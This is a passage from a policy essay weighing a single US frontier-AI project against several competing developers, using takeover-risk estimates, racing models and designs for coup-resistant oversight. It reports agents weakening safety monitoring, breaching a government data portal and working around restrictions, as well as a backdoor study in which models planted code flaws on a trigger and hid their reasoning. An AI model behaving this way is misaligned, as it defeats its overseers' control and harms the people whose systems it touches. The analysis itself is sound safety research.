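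| 3 | 14.3% | 11% | 24% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 10% | 34% |

If the two catastrophes are equally bad, two projects are best here. One and three are almost equally good, and six is clearly worst. Someone comparing only one project with six would support a full merger and miss the better option of two projects.

The result depends on how well two projects check each other. They might collude, or both become dependent on the same president. If that raised the risk of human takeover with two projects from 12 to 17 percent, their total chance of either catastrophe would be 25 percent, and three projects would narrowly be the best choice. If all the projects failed at alignment for the same reasons, the risk of AI takeover would stay at 5 percent however many there were, and six would be best.

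Governments also can't control the number of frontier developers precisely. Two companies could become one if either went bankrupt or fell too far behind, so a government that wanted at least two might be wise to keep three.

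## Would one project reduce race-driven misalignment?

Two or three developers can still race each other. Whether a government should go further and merge them depends partly on *r*, the share of AI takeover risk that a single project would remove. Fewer projects would take fewer gambles, but most supporters favor a merger because a developer without rivals could be more careful. However, merging the American developers would leave at least one rival, China, which might race harder in response.

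### How a race makes developers careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the team's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster.

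The value of µ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is small, almost any team can win by taking enough risks.

Unlike a neutral observer, each team also cares who wins. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind losing if *e* is 0, but if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad to the team as a disaster.

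Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and all of them choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

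s = µ/(en)

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

What the teams know about capabilities changes how they act. A team that knows only its own capability has room to take precautions if it is strong, but has a reason to take risks if it is weak. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 1.

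| Enmity (*e*) | Teams | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely here, and in every row the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. This is awkward for regulators who want companies to publish what their models can do, because companies would also learn how close their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder.

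Adding teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

In the model, a single team has no rival to beat and chooses total safety, so a complete merger removes all of the risk. But this result depends on the assumption that any team willing to go slowly can achieve total safety. A real developer could take every precaution it knew of and still build a misaligned AI. The model therefore describes how race-driven risk changes but doesn't estimate how much of the total risk is race-driven.

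The model is more useful for a partial merger. For example, four American companies might be racing one Chinese competitor, with no team sure how capable any of them is, itself included. Merging the American companies would reduce the number of teams from five to two. If enmity is 1 both before and after the merger, the risk falls from 80 to 50 percent, a relative reduction (*r*) of about 38 percent.

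But the risk in this version depends on *e* multiplied by *n*, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as dangerous as two with an enmity of 1. American companies compete for customers, and some of their leaders might not much mind if another American company won the race. The leaders of two national projects would mind a great deal if they each expected the winner to dominate the world. If the merger raised enmity from 0.4 to 1, *r* would be zero, and if it raised enmity further, *r* would be negative.

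### Two races

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. A single American project would end only the race among American companies, and perhaps not entirely. Davidson and Hadshar point out in their Forethought note that teams inside one project might still race each other.

The race among American companies is also the easiest for governments to control without a merger. Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation is much harder to enforce between sovereign states.

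How much the race with China matters depends partly on how close it is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The leading American labs also have stronger models that they haven't released, so their lead could be longer than either comparison suggests.

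A three-month lead leaves little time to be careful. The three-month delay that officials consider in Aschenbrenner's example would use up the whole lead.

### Would pooled computing power buy time?

Davidson and Hadshar describe how a merger could reduce racing with China by making the United States faster. American companies currently divide their chips among competing training runs. A single project could combine them, reach roughly human-level AI sooner, and then have more time to slow down before China caught up.

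The version of the Armstrong model with public capabilities supports this argument, since the winner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. If enmity is 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the risk of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. But if the merger also doubled enmity, from 0.5 to 1, the winner would be no safer than before.

China could also shorten the lead by merging its own developers. Suppose American companies are 24 months from superintelligence and Chinese companies are 27 months away. If a merger makes the American effort a quarter faster, it takes about 19 months and the lead grows to almost 8. If a Chinese merger has the same effect, China arrives after 21.6 months and the American lead is only 2.4 months, slightly shorter than the original 3. If bureaucracy limits the American speedup to a tenth while China still becomes a quarter faster, the lead disappears.

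These speedups are hypothetical, and a Chinese merger might go worse than an American one. The United States has more chips to pool. But the example shows that the American project has to gain more from merging than China does just to keep its existing lead.

The US government can also try to lengthen the lead without merging AI developers. Chinese companies had used overseas data centers to get around earlier export controls, but a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply them with significant computing power. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas data centers entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026). If export controls can lengthen the lead, a supporter of a merger should count only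 the lead that the merger would add beyond them.

A longer lead reduces risk only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down, and *AI 2040* predicts that whoever is winning won't have much of a lead and won't slow down alone. Rendall and colleagues similarly criticize Aschenbrenner for assuming that Washington would consider AI safety an important goal. A single project would let the Trump administration decide how to use the lead, and they think it has shown far more interest in global dominance than in whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

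### How China might respond

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the most detailed argument that a national project would backfire. It accepts, for the sake of argument, the belief that usually motivates such a project, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If China believes this too, it has to regard an American project as a threat to its survival.

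China could respond by stealing the project's research, which would shrink the lead. If security were too good for that, China would have a stronger reason to attack the data centers while it still could, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Concentrating the work in a few secure places would make it easier to destroy. China might hold back if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would have to be close, leaving the United States no spare time for safety.

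Katzke and Futerman also argue that an AI could gain such an advantage only by improving extremely fast, because otherwise other countries would keep up. Fast improvement makes an AI hard to control. Methods that worked on one system might fail on a much more capable successor, and researchers would have very little time to find new ones.

In their example, the US government believes there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of the superintelligence it is about to build. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it goes ahead. The example includes no domestic competitor, so a monopoly would make the same choice.

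Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, and if several powers did so, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

A war would be terrible even without an AI takeover, so that harm belongs in *x* with the other effects. Only the extra haste and the loss of the lead affect *r*. There are also reasons to doubt that China would go to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If China's leaders dismissed it, they would have less reason to attack, but also less reason to race.

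China may not be racing very hard now. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on chip sales, for instance by allowing some exports of Nvidia's H200. This is good news about *a*, but it weakens the case for a merger, because the less China is racing now, the more an American project could provoke it to speed up.

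### Could both countries hold back?

Katzke and Futerman think the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. To fit their description, a country that races alone should get 2 points and the other 0. (Their printed table swaps these two numbers, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the other country does.) If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 10p points from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above about 11 percent.

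That threshold is very low because winning alone is worth only 2 points in the example. If it were worth 8, the threshold would be 33 percent, and above 10 the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous even to its owner should expect a trust dilemma, but someone who is optimistic about alignment and about what their own country would do with the power might not.

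*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study whether self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. So far, the US and Chinese governments have only started talking. According to Axios, they agreed in September 2026 to begin a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

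A merger could help or hurt these talks. Chinese inspectors would have fewer American developers to watch, and Washington could stop its own project more easily than it could stop five companies. But a sudden national project would look like preparation for a race, and in the trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. If Washington wanted both a merger and an agreement, negotiating the agreement first would be safer.

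### Slowing several companies without merging them

If regulation can slow American companies down, merging them into one project would reduce domestic racing by less. The main US effort so far is the accord that companies signed with the White House in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

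Auditors could make it harder to hide dangerous shortcuts. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that met all of these deadlines could still race, because neither a safety team nor an auditor obliges it to wait while its competitors train larger models.

Some outside evaluators now work inside the labs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other organizations, though it can ask them to delay publication as well as redact confidential information.

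Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it is doing. METR can tell the public that a company is taking a dangerous risk, but somebody else has to stop the company.

The companies might prefer to slow down together, but antitrust law makes this difficult. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November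 opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance.

A single project would avoid this problem because it would have no competitors to make an illegal agreement with. A law requiring every company to pause under the same conditions would also avoid it, because the companies would not need to agree to anything among themselves. The lawsuit is therefore a good reason not to rely on the companies to organize a slowdown themselves, but a much weaker reason to merge them.

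Fear of China could also weaken domestic regulation. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration and other critics of AI rules already warn that such rules would make the United States lose ground to its competitors. Davidson and Hadshar think it is pretty feasible to regulate the worst effects of racing among American companies, but if politics makes this less feasible than they think, a merger would help more. The same political pressure would also affect how carefully a government ran its own project.

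### Do competitors make each other safer?

Competition doesn't always make companies more reckless. It exposes them to scrutiny from rivals and customers, and Davidson and Hadshar say it could also lead them to publish safety research to look more responsible. If these "races to the top" are strong enough, a merger would remove a useful incentive to be safe.

The labs' agreements with outside evaluators could be an example of competition encouraging safety measures. OpenAI announced agreements with more organizations than Anthropic had, about a month after Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI may have been responding to the White House accord rather than to Anthropic, but a single project would have had no competitor to imitate or surpass.

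There is also evidence that competition has not forced companies to copy each other's best practices. *The current bottleneck is political will*, an essay by the head of an AI policy think tank, cites ratings by SaferAI in which Anthropic scored highest, at 35 percent. A company that adopted the best of its competitors' practices would score 59 percent. The essay also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who now thinks that about 40 known measures, none of them very hard, would probably prevent much of the problem, but has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies will have the time or willingness to carry out. If Shlegeris is right, a large share of the risk comes from haste or indifference, and a developer with more time could remove a lot of it.

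The agent incidents of 2026 are harder to interpret. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. One of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government didn't learn of it until September. OpenAI also described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

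These incidents are evidence against a strong race to the top, since both companies gave agents access to systems that their safeguards couldn't reliably protect. But they don't show that competition was the cause, because a monopoly's engineers could also give an agent too much access. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a precaution that puts a company at a disadvantage in a race.

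Agents from both companies also failed in similar ways, so their training may share the same flaws. A merged developer would probably inherit those flaws, and its extra time would help only if someone knew how to fix them.

The companies disclosed the incidents publicly, though late. A government project might have classified them, and that secrecy would cancel some of the benefit of going slowly.

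### Greenblatt's estimates

Very few people have published estimates of how much a different approach to AI development would reduce the risk of takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, did so in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which describes several levels of political will. *The current bottleneck is political will* summarizes the two ends of the comparison and gives Greenblatt's revised 2026 figure.

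| Scenario | What happens | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Plan D | Roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to carry out safety measures | 45% |
| Plan A, 2025 estimate | A strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown | 7% |
| Plan A, 2026 estimate | The same approach | 19% |

Going from Plan D to Plan A would remove about 84 percent of the risk by the original estimate and 58 percent by the revised one. Greenblatt still expects Plan A to help a great deal, but such a large revision in about a year shows how uncertain the figures are.

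Neither percentage is an estimate of *r* for a single project. Plan A reduces the risk because governments take the danger seriously, the United States and China stop racing, and researchers have time to apply what they learn. A government could create a single project without any of this happening. Plan A doesn't require a merger either, since *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, keeps many companies at the frontier.

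A single project could easily be more dangerous than Plan A. Suppose a project would cut the risk in Plan D by 30 percent, from 45 to 31.5 percent. If the real alternative were Plan A, with a risk of 19 percent, the same project would raise the risk by about two thirds.

But Plan A is not very likely to be the alternative. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors individually give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. If it did happen, they estimate about a 48 percent chance that the deal would fail or be badly weakened in its first decade. With a 10 percent chance of Plan A and a 90 percent chance of Plan D, the average risk would still be over 42 percent. A supporter of a single project can therefore admit that Plan A is better and still compare the project mainly with Plan D.

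### A plausible range for *r*

Greenblatt's figures give a rough idea of how much risk a slower, more cooperative approach might remove. If *a* is 20 percent and about 58 percent of it would disappear under something like Plan A, then about 12 points are avoidable and 8 would remain. The 12 points probably overstate the risk caused by racing, because Plan A also includes more effort on safety. Suppose, purely as a guess, that racing among American companies and racing with China each account for 6 of the 12 points.

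| What else happens | AI takeover risk with several projects | With one American project | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer lead removes a third of the risk from racing with China | 20% | 12% | 40% |
| China doesn't react | 20% | 14% | 30% |
| China's reaction increases its part of the risk by half | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| China's reaction doubles its part of the risk | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| China doesn't react, but regulation would have halved the domestic part anyway | 17% | 14% | 18% |
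| The same regulation, and China's reaction doubles its part | 17% | 20% | −18% |

Even the bottom row is based on the assumption that the single project would end all racing inside the United States. If the project's teams competed for resources or its director wanted fast results, it would do worse than that row shows.

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralizing wouldn't significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover, which would put *r* near zero. Scher's argument implies an *r* of 78 percent, but only if each company's risk is independent of the others', and it leaves out China. For an American project that still has to compete with China, an *r* between 0 and 30 percent seems reasonable, though it could be negative if the project were badly timed or aggressive. If *d* is 5 points, the break-even risk of AI takeover is 28 percent when *r* is 15 percent and 16 percent when *r*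 is 30 percent.

If the United States and China had already agreed to stop racing each other, the domestic race would be the only source of avoidable risk left. The total risk would be 14 percent, and a merger that removed 6 of those percentage points would have an *r* of 43 percent. But an agreement that slowed AI development would have to slow the American companies too, which might leave little racing for a merger to end.

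## Can a single project be designed so that nobody can seize it?

A single American project that removes 30 percent of the risk of AI takeover would still do more harm than good if it added much risk of human takeover. If *a* is 20 percent, *c* is 10 percent and the two catastrophes are equally bad, the project breaks even when it adds about 6 percentage points. If it removes only 15 percent of the risk, it breaks even at about 3 points. Supporters therefore need a design that keeps *d* small.

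### The Pre-Training Project

One idea is to give the project as little to do as possible. A "Pre-Training Project" would train base models, test them for catastrophic risks, and do whatever later training those two jobs require. The law would ban it from doing anything else. More than five private companies would fine-tune the models, turn them into products, check that each product was safe for its use, and sell access. The project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices, decide what people used AI for, or spend huge profits on politics. Only the project could pre-train models, so the companies couldn't race each other to do it.

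This would prevent much of the ordinary harm of a monopoly, but it would do less to prevent a coup. The project could still do later training to build AI agents for its own research, so it would have a workforce of frontier AI. Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note sketches a version in which the project has to share models close to its best, but not the best ones. Once AI speeds up AI research, even a short delay could leave the companies far behind. The director could also have the agents put a hidden loyalty into the base model. Every company would then build on that model, so the companies would not be independent checks.

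If the companies received the model weights and not just remote access, they would still employ many experts with a commercial reason to look for planted flaws. But the director or the president could stop sharing new models at any time, citing security. The companies couldn't legally train a replacement, and after a few years they might no longer have the staff or the computing clusters to try.

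### Limits on money, and access for Congress and the courts

Davidson and Hadshar also suggest restricting the project's right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby. These limits would make it harder for the project to buy influence gradually, and without revenue it would depend on Congress for its budget. However, a president who wanted to misuse the project wouldn't need its money, and Congress would hesitate to cut off funds once the armed forces relied on its AI.

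Forethought's coup report recommends that several branches of government, and ideally allied countries, oversee any single project. The legislature might have to approve hiring or firing the project's leaders. Lawmakers from every major party would learn what the models could do, who was using them, and how much computing power each use took. The models would alert independent officials if anyone asked for help with a coup.

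The report proposes sharing some of the AI as well as information about it. Every party would get AI that is good at political strategy, so that none had an overwhelming advantage. People who defend critical systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. AI that designs weapons would stay inside the government, but several agencies would supervise it.

Sharing strategic AI is probably the most useful of these measures, because an opposition party could use it to spot a power grab that its own staff would miss. But all of these measures require Congress to know what to ask for. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that oversight of government AI is already very limited, since legislatures often lack access and expertise and much of the work is secret. Courts are also limited because they can act only when somebody brings a case, which nobody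 can do over a program they haven't heard of.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

A director who wants to plant a hidden loyalty has to change the training data, the code or the finished weights. The coup report proposes splitting this work among teams, so that the people who write the rules for a model's behavior aren't the ones who train it. Several people would review all the code. The project would also compute a fingerprint of each finished model, a short string derived from its weights, and store copies of the fingerprint in several safe places. If anyone later altered the weights, their fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies.

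A fingerprint can reveal tampering after training, but not a loyalty that was there from the start. To find such a loyalty, auditors have to examine the model itself, and the evidence on how well they can do this is mixed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to train this behavior out failed and instead taught the models to hide their reasoning. In another experiment, auditors found a hidden goal that researchers had planted, but only when they had privileged access.

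Audits can work, but the project decides how much access the auditors get. The coup report says security should hold even against the most senior executives, who could otherwise demand an exception. But it is hard to see who would enforce this if the president also wanted the exception.

### A board with the power to stop training

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, gives a detailed plan for running a US government project but takes no position on whether there should be one. The plan's seven features include emergency pauses, internal audits, planning for crises with China, and research on verifying a treaty. Most are meant to prevent an AI takeover, so they would mainly raise *r*. The plan does not set out to cover the risk of concentrated power, but parts of it would also lower *d*.

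Any technical employee could have a training run stopped immediately by contacting one designated colleague, though longer pauses would need more senior approval. Employees could also dissent anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the dispute. A special inspector general could audit the project. Above them all, a supermajority of a civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each major step, including the start of pre-training, the use of a new model inside the project, and any expansion of what the model can access.

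The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe and would have no say over what the government used it for. A director planning a coup would want a model that does exactly what it is told, and such a model might pass every test. The plan does include preparing for an attempted coup inside the project, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That could work against a rogue director, but a president who was behind the coup would also command the military.

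Hastings-Woodhouse partly models the board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates the safety board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. In recent years it has lost most of its members without anyone having to abolish it or break a law. According to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025), the board has not had all five members since before the Covid pandemic, and it lost its quorum in January 2025 when its chair retired. By late October only one member was left (Shetty 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). The Spokesman-Review, citing congressional auditors, warned that after a year without a quorum the board would be able to offer little more than nonbinding advice.

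Presidents can now also fire the members of many such boards. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled a 1935 precedent that had barred presidents from firing Federal Trade Commission members without cause. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that the president can remove the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the decision also effectively ended the requirement that the commission include both parties, because a president can fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

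The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently and let one of its governors stay in office while her case continues. Congress could try to model an AGI board on the Fed. But a board that decides whether a government project may train a weapon-grade AI looks much more like an executive agency than a central bank does.

The proposed board has one advantage over the nuclear board. The Energy Department can keep working when the nuclear board is empty, but an AGI project that needs a supermajority to proceed would have to stop at the next checkpoint. A president who fired the board could then continue the project only by getting allies confirmed by the Senate or openly ignoring the law. Congress could make other safeguards harder to neglect by also requiring the project to stop when its overseers are absent.

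### Centralizing without Congress

Congress might not get to design the project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president could centralize AI development through the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to make companies accept defense contracts and to control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. The president could direct so much computing power to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model, which would effectively ban rival projects without nationalizing any company.

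Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers dispute whether this is feasible without approval from Congress or the courts. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that presidents have barely used the act's power to allocate resources since the Korean War, and that courts are skeptical when officials claim vast authority from vague wording. But he points out that Hegseth could influence Anthropic without winning in court, as long as his threat to use the act was credible.

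This route would probably raise *d*. Only Congress can give a board binding legal authority, so a project created under the act would start without such a board. By the time Congress debated adding one, the project's leaders might already be powerful enough to influence the result.

### Rules that the people in power can drop

Davidson and Hadshar object that a government can drop inconvenient rules. This objection applies to all these designs, because any safeguards on a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". If a monopoly stops sharing its best models, somebody has to force it to resume. As its AI becomes more capable, the safeguards would matter more and be harder to enforce.

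A time limit, like the one Hadshar and MacAskill want in their Forethought essay on world government, faces the same problem. The Defense Production Act was also temporary, but Congress has extended it many times since the Korean War. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have turned it from a wartime measure into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In October 2026, the Trump administration planned to use it to increase gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). Congress would find it even harder to let an AGI project expire while China was still building AI.

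Forethought's coup report says that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but argues that safeguards would still reduce the risk substantially. Removing some of them would require several people's consent, as with limits on use that the developer enforces technically, or the split encryption keys in MacAskill's coalition plan. Safeguards could also prevent a clear opportunity to seize power from arising, and leaders might never consider doing so without one.

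Competition also depends on policy, as supporters of a single project can point out, since a president might be able to end it with the Defense Production Act. But merging five companies would be much more public than withholding one model from a congressional committee, a small act that might stay secret for years. Rich and well-informed opponents could also fight the merger in court.

Suppose a project without safeguards would add 20 points to the risk of human takeover, and that each of four safeguards independently stops half of the attempts that get past the others. Together they would cut *d* to 1.25 points. With *r* at 30 percent, the break-even point would fall from 49 to 4 percent. But if there were a one in four chance that whoever attempts a takeover could switch off all four safeguards at once, *d* would be 5.9 points and the break-even point 19 percent. Adding more safeguards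 of the same kind could never bring *d* below 5 points, so reducing the chance that they can all be switched off at once would help much more.

### Nuclear weapons and coups

The atomic bomb is the best precedent for a government monopoly on a decisive technology. After the bombing of Japan, President Truman reserved for himself any future decision to use the bomb, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb. In 1946 Congress added another check by giving custody of the weapons to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission.

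The commission's custody didn't last. In August 1950 the government moved some non-nuclear components to bases in Britain, and Truman authorized a further transfer in April 1951, according to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*. When Eisenhower became president in 1953, the commission still held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 bombs. When he left office in 1961, the military controlled about 90 percent of some 18,000. Presidents agreed to this shift, without anyone seizing the weapons, because the Cold War made it seem sensible to keep them close to the forces that might use them.

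The president's control over the use of nuclear weapons has lasted. It has kept generals from starting a nuclear war on their own, but it does not constrain the president, who would be one of the people most able to misuse a single AI project.

Coups have also tested control of nuclear weapons. In 1961, French generals rebelled in Algeria, where France tested a nuclear device during the coup. Their revolt didn't spark a general uprising and collapsed within days (19FortyFive, 2023). In 1991, Soviet plotters put Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and cut him off from the nuclear chain of command. Authority over the weapons passed to officers linked to the plot, according to the Taipei Times (2023), which also mentions attempts to commandeer weapons in China and Pakistan. None succeeded, partly because of effective defenses and partly because adversaries held back.

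This record is only mildly reassuring. The Soviet safeguards let authority pass to the wrong people as soon as the plotters had isolated one man. The coup still failed after about three days, because nuclear weapons couldn't make soldiers and citizens in Moscow obey. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would supply the obedience that these plotters lacked.

An executive coup is also a greater worry than a military coup for a project close to the president. Davidson notes in the AXRP interview that an executive coup often has no single decisive moment. Empty board seats, dismissals that courts allow and secrecy that officials can justify would all help a president attempting one. But these can also happen when nobody is planning a coup, so overseers would find it hard to know when to sound the alarm.

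Together, the nuclear cases and Davidson's account suggest that safeguards work better when breaking them takes a single obvious act that requires many people's cooperation. Neither gives a success rate that would apply to AI.

### Who would be in charge

The same design could have a very different *d* under different leaders. The board's weak legal position would hardly matter under a president who respected the board, but a president who wanted personal control could exploit every gap described above. Supporters might reasonably trust the president who founds the project, but they can't choose that president's successors. If each president had an independent 10 percent chance of trying to misuse the project, the chance that at least one of three would try would be about 27 percent.

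The quality of government also affects what would happen without a single project. Davidson and Hadshar caution that a government able to run one project well could probably regulate several companies well too. The table uses invented figures to show how this affects *d*.

| Government | Human takeover risk with several projects | With one project | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and law-abiding | 4% | 7% | 3 points |
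| Careless or power-hungry | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

Comparing a careful government's project with a bad government's regulation would make the project seem to lower the risk by 13 points. The opposite mistake would make the project seem to raise it by 36 points. If the two kinds of government are equally likely, the average *d* is 11.5 points.

A careful government also has less need for a single project, because it could reduce racing by regulating the companies. Under a bad government, a merger would prevent more racing, but the government would be dangerous if it owned the merged project. Anyone who wants a single project because they expect regulation to fail therefore has to explain why the same officials would run the project well.

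### How large is *d*?

Nobody has measured *d*. No country has ever had a monopoly on frontier AI, and Davidson and Hadshar say only that a single project might increase the concentration of power "massively" or "just a bit", depending on its design.

Still, *d* has an upper limit, because not everyone who could seize power would try. Suppose the chance that somebody tries to use frontier AI to take over is 40 percent, and the checks in a world with several projects stop three quarters of attempts, so *c* is 10 percent. If a single project doesn't change the chance of an attempt, *d* depends only on the share of attempts its safeguards stop.

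| Share of attempts stopped with one project | Human takeover risk | *d* | Break-even AI takeover risk if *r* is 30% | If *r* is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 2 points | 7% | 13% |
| 50% | 20% | 10 points | 29% | 45% |
| 25% | 30% | 20 points | 49% | 66% |
| None | 40% | 30 points | 63% | 77% |

The top row requires safeguards almost as good as competition, and none of the designs above seems that reliable if the president attempts the takeover. The bottom row is also unlikely, since Congress, the courts and the project's own staff would probably stop some attempts. For an American project whose safeguards Congress had written into law before it began, a *d* of 3 to 15 points seems a reasonable judgment, though someone who shared Aschenbrenner's view that chief executives are more dangerous than presidents could defend a value below zero. If a president created the project under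 the Defense Production Act, without a board or a new law, *d* would probably be near the top of that range or above it.

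## Is a human takeover as bad as an AI takeover?

Adding 5 or 10 percentage points to the risk of human takeover counts fully against a single project only if a human takeover is as bad as an AI takeover. In most of the examples so far, *w* equals 1, which treats the two as equally bad.

Estimating *w* means comparing three futures. Suppose a future without any takeover is worth 100, one under a human ruler is worth 60, and one under misaligned AI is worth nothing. A human takeover then loses 40 points and an AI takeover loses 100, so *w* is 0.4. If free societies would waste many of their opportunities, and a future without a takeover is worth only 70, *w* falls to 0.14. If the future under misaligned AI is instead worth 30, and the other two are worth 100 and 60, *w* rises to 0.57. People who agree on the value of a future under a human ruler can therefore still disagree about *w*.

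### Davidson's comparison

Tom Davidson argues for a high value in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He first compares the values we should expect humans and AIs to have before anyone has seized power. People fall well short of their own moral standards, partly because evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness. Developers can choose what they reward an AI for, and they can watch it much more closely than anyone can watch a person. Today's chatbots are more patient and less selfish than most people. Davidson therefore expects a typical human-level AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

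He then considers what a takeover would suggest about the AI or person responsible. If an AI has seized power, its developers' alignment methods have failed, so its values are probably worse than a typical AI's. A person who has seized power is probably more ruthless and self-important than most.

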